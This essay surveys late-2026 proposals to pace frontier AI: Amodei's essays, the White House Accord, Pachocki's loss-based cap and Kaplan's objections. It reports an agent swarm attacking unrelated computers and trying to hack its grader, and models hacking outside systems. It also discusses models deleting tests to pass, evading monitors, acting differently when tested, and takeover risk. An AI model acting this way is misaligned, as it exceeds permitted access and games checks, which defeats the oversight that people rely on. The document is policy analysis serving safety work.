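The argument is weaker for harm that bypasses institutions. An AI agent can break into a company's computers even if the company hasn't adopted AI. Slow institutions are also slow to protect people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this point in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), where he compared governments to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-talking tree. He admitted that good policy had been hard to design, even for people who wanted to act, because they didn't know what form AI's effects would take. Safety advocates had mostly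 settled for measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws, limits on chip exports and data on jobs. By the autumn he thought the industry needed to slow down as well.

### Amodei's two essays

In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and he thought this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it.

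His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of agents attacked computers that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading it. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

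He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't act as coherent agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

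The bacteria comparison raises a problem for his own plan. If the ceiling is very high, the systems that matter most may differ from today's models as much as today's differ from those of 2023, and some of what researchers learn in the extra time won't apply to them. The plan works best if dangerous systems are fairly similar to present ones. That seems a reasonable assumption for the next year or two but not for the long run, which is an argument for slowing down repeatedly.

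Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators such as METR the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where competition law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its competitors.

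On 30 November he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law built on five principles:

- companies must assess the risks of their models
- outsiders must test the models and audit the companies
- evaluators must work inside the companies
- speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement
- companies must pace the frontier itself

He still rejects a halt. He thinks it is infeasible and that it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and mean giving up great benefits. He also believes that people can build AI safely, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed this.

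Anthropic has also adopted two measures voluntarily, according to Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The company has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

A wait slows research by less than its length, because staff can keep using the previous model. If the new model makes research $s$ times as fast as the old one does, a wait of $W$ days costs

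$$W\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

days of progress. The values of $s$ here are invented:

| Wait | Lost if the new model is 1.3 times as fast | Lost if it is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 14 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 21 days | 45 days |

A fourteen-day wait therefore slows development very little. It slows development more when the new model is a bigger improvement, which makes the rule useful to people who can't predict how big the next improvement will be. The wait also gives evaluators two weeks to examine a model before it helps build its successor, though that may not be long enough to find a well-hidden problem.

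### The White House Accord

Between the two essays, the US government produced an agreement of its own. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google's Sundar Pichai, Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump ordered federal agencies to use that day instead of "artificial intelligence", so the title tells you nothing about how capable the models are.)

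The accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Companies should also make sure that models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
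3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord allows that laws might eventually make sense but creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility.

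The accord is about how companies check their models. None of its four layers limits how capable a model may be or how soon the next one may follow. The accord's most useful feature for setting the pace is the independent auditor, because any agreement to do that would need someone to verify that companies comply.

That same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report bears on how far companies' internal controls can be trusted.

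### A limit based on loss

Pachocki's proposal, published in November, would restrict how capable models become. In its central passage, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would commit to common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Another limit and milestone would follow the first.

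In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while. Ajeya Cotra of METR called loss a natural measure to base limits on.

Its main attraction is that nobody has to know in advance what the next model will be able to do. Pachocki can't name the abilities he expects between 0.68 and 0.70, and a rule of the form "no model that can do X" requires someone to think of X first. Loss can also be measured during training, so a company could see that it was approaching the limit and stop, whereas most tests of ability need a finished model. At the recent pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about eleven weeks, so there isn't much time to agree on a number.

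Davidmanheim objects that differences between tokenizers would distort a shared limit. Claude's tokenizer cuts text into more pieces per word, which would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. Larsen and colleagues, at the AI Futures Project, think a reasonable third party could easily solve this by making a shared dataset for testing every company.

The objections Kaplan raised in his reply on 4 December are harder to deal with. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, sets out three of them.

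**Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning.** OpenAI's o3 was more capable than GPT-4.5 but had a higher loss, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. A safety limit needs an upper bound on what a model can do. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains Kaplan's conclusion that loss shows roughly the least a model can do and doesn't bound the most.

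By Ivanov's estimate, models with a fixed loss improve at 52% of the usual pace. If that continues, a year's progress would take about 1.9 years under a cap, or between 1.3 and 2.9 years given his margin of error. He treats this as the largest slowdown a cap could achieve. The actual slowdown may be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find a way to build smarter systems despite the cap.

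**Companies can make the number worse on purpose.** Kaplan thinks a company could change its training so that the measured loss rises while the model stays just as capable, at almost no cost. To see how small the change could be, imagine a model that moves 3% of its probability at every step onto a token that never occurs. The probability of each correct token falls to 97% of what it was, which adds

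$$-\ln 0.97 \approx 0.03$$

to the loss. A model at 0.69 now reports 0.72. Its ranking of the possible next words is the same as before, and the company can ignore the useless token whenever it runs the model.

An auditor who read the code would catch this trick. Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones, and it may sometimes be unclear whether a change is a trick at all. For example, a company might have good technical reasons for training its model to predict several tokens at once, which might also happen to raise the model's measured loss. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training programs and datasets, then briefly retrain the model to bring out any ability the company has hidden.

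**A cap could push companies towards riskier training.** If developers can't improve pretraining, they will do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from people's intentions. The model practises in environments, which are sets of tasks with a way of scoring them, and a flaw in the scoring can teach it the wrong behaviour. For instance, if a coding environment gives full marks whenever no test fails, a model can score well by deleting the tests. Anthropic has thousands of environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents.

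This objection worries me less as a reason to reject the cap than as a reason not to adopt it alone.

 

Larsen and colleagues take a similar view. They say the proposal is incomplete because it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, and that further limits could follow once companies had accepted one. They are more concerned that, under the cap, researchers would go on finding better methods that their company couldn't yet use. If methods improve threefold a year and chip capacity grows 2.5 times, a company that waited a year could start its next run with 7.5 times the effective compute, and that jump would undo some of the delay. They still think the cap would do more good than harm, but would much prefer a version that also limited progress in methods.

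### What Kaplan would measure

Kaplan wants companies to keep sharing loss figures and to also track how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the results.

He doesn't suggest going back to training compute, which some laws use. California's SB 53, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan revealed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that, and several used far less. Reasoning training also turns compute into ability at a different rate from pretraining, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. A threshold can therefore miss a very capable model, although Kaplan thinks compute may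 still be the most important resource in AI development.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of its compute that a company spends on making AI more capable. Companies would disclose how they use their chips, and auditors would check. In one example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by a year, but they think that delay is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover.

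| Measure | When the company knows it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | During training | Misses reinforcement learning and is easy to distort |
| Capability after training | Once the model exists | Depends on the tests, tools and settings |
| Ability to evade monitors | Once the model exists | A model may behave better when it recognises a test |
| Speed-up of AI research | After months of use | Hard to separate from other causes of progress |
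| Share of compute spent on research | Continuously, with audits | Better methods get more out of the same share |

Testing whether a model can evade monitors seems the most useful of Kaplan's measures, because it compares the model directly with existing safeguards, so nobody has to guess where the limit is or which index score is dangerous. If the model evades the monitor, the company isn't ready for it. But the test comes after training. Pachocki also expects models to get better at noticing when they are being tested, so a pass will mean less as models improve.

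Loss, by contrast, gives an early warning but no information about safeguards. A sensible rule might use loss to decide when a company must stop and check, and the monitoring tests to decide whether it may continue. Both men are closer to this position than the headlines make them appear. Pachocki asked for limits based on loss "and other measurements", which companies could cross only with better monitoring, and Kaplan says he is eager to work on shared measures.

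### Who should decide

Dave Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, objects to the companies making these choices at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei means what he says, but argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, that the company can revise them when they get in its way, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares.

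Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can fine them heavily. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn that much from the same funders, they aren't independent, and if they earn a fifth of that, many will eventually apply for a job at the company they are supposed to check. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

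METR's experience at Anthropic partly supports Karpf, because the company's redactions prevented outsiders from checking the main conclusions. But Karpf wrote in September, and Amodei has since proposed a law with compulsory evaluators, which makes it harder to argue that he wants the industry to regulate itself. Who writes that law and who employs the evaluators still matter a great deal.

The commercial suspicion is difficult to test. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the 14-day wait and the delay, which suggests investors didn't expect either to cost much, though they may also have been reacting to something else. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue and some of its lead for safety before, and he describes a "race to the top" in which good practices attract staff and competitors copy them. He concedes that this works best for a company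 in the lead, and that leading speeds up everyone else. A measure that hurt Anthropic more than its competitors would be better evidence of sincerity than any essay, but a rule can be sound even if the company proposing it has a bad motive.

### The fear of losing to China

Other critics fear that American companies would slow down while Chinese ones caught up. Amodei shares this fear enough to oppose a halt and support continued limits on chip exports, but he also wants safety talks with China. The White House has agreed to a hotline with China for reporting incidents but has been less willing to go further. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's refusal in early October.

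Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, partly because the American methods available to steal would be less advanced. This is plausible while China is behind, but it can't justify a slowdown long enough for China to take the lead.

It also depends on how the Americans slow down. Under a cap on loss alone, companies would keep discovering better methods and leave them unused, so there would be more to steal each month. A Chinese company that obtained those methods and was not bound by any agreement could use them at once.
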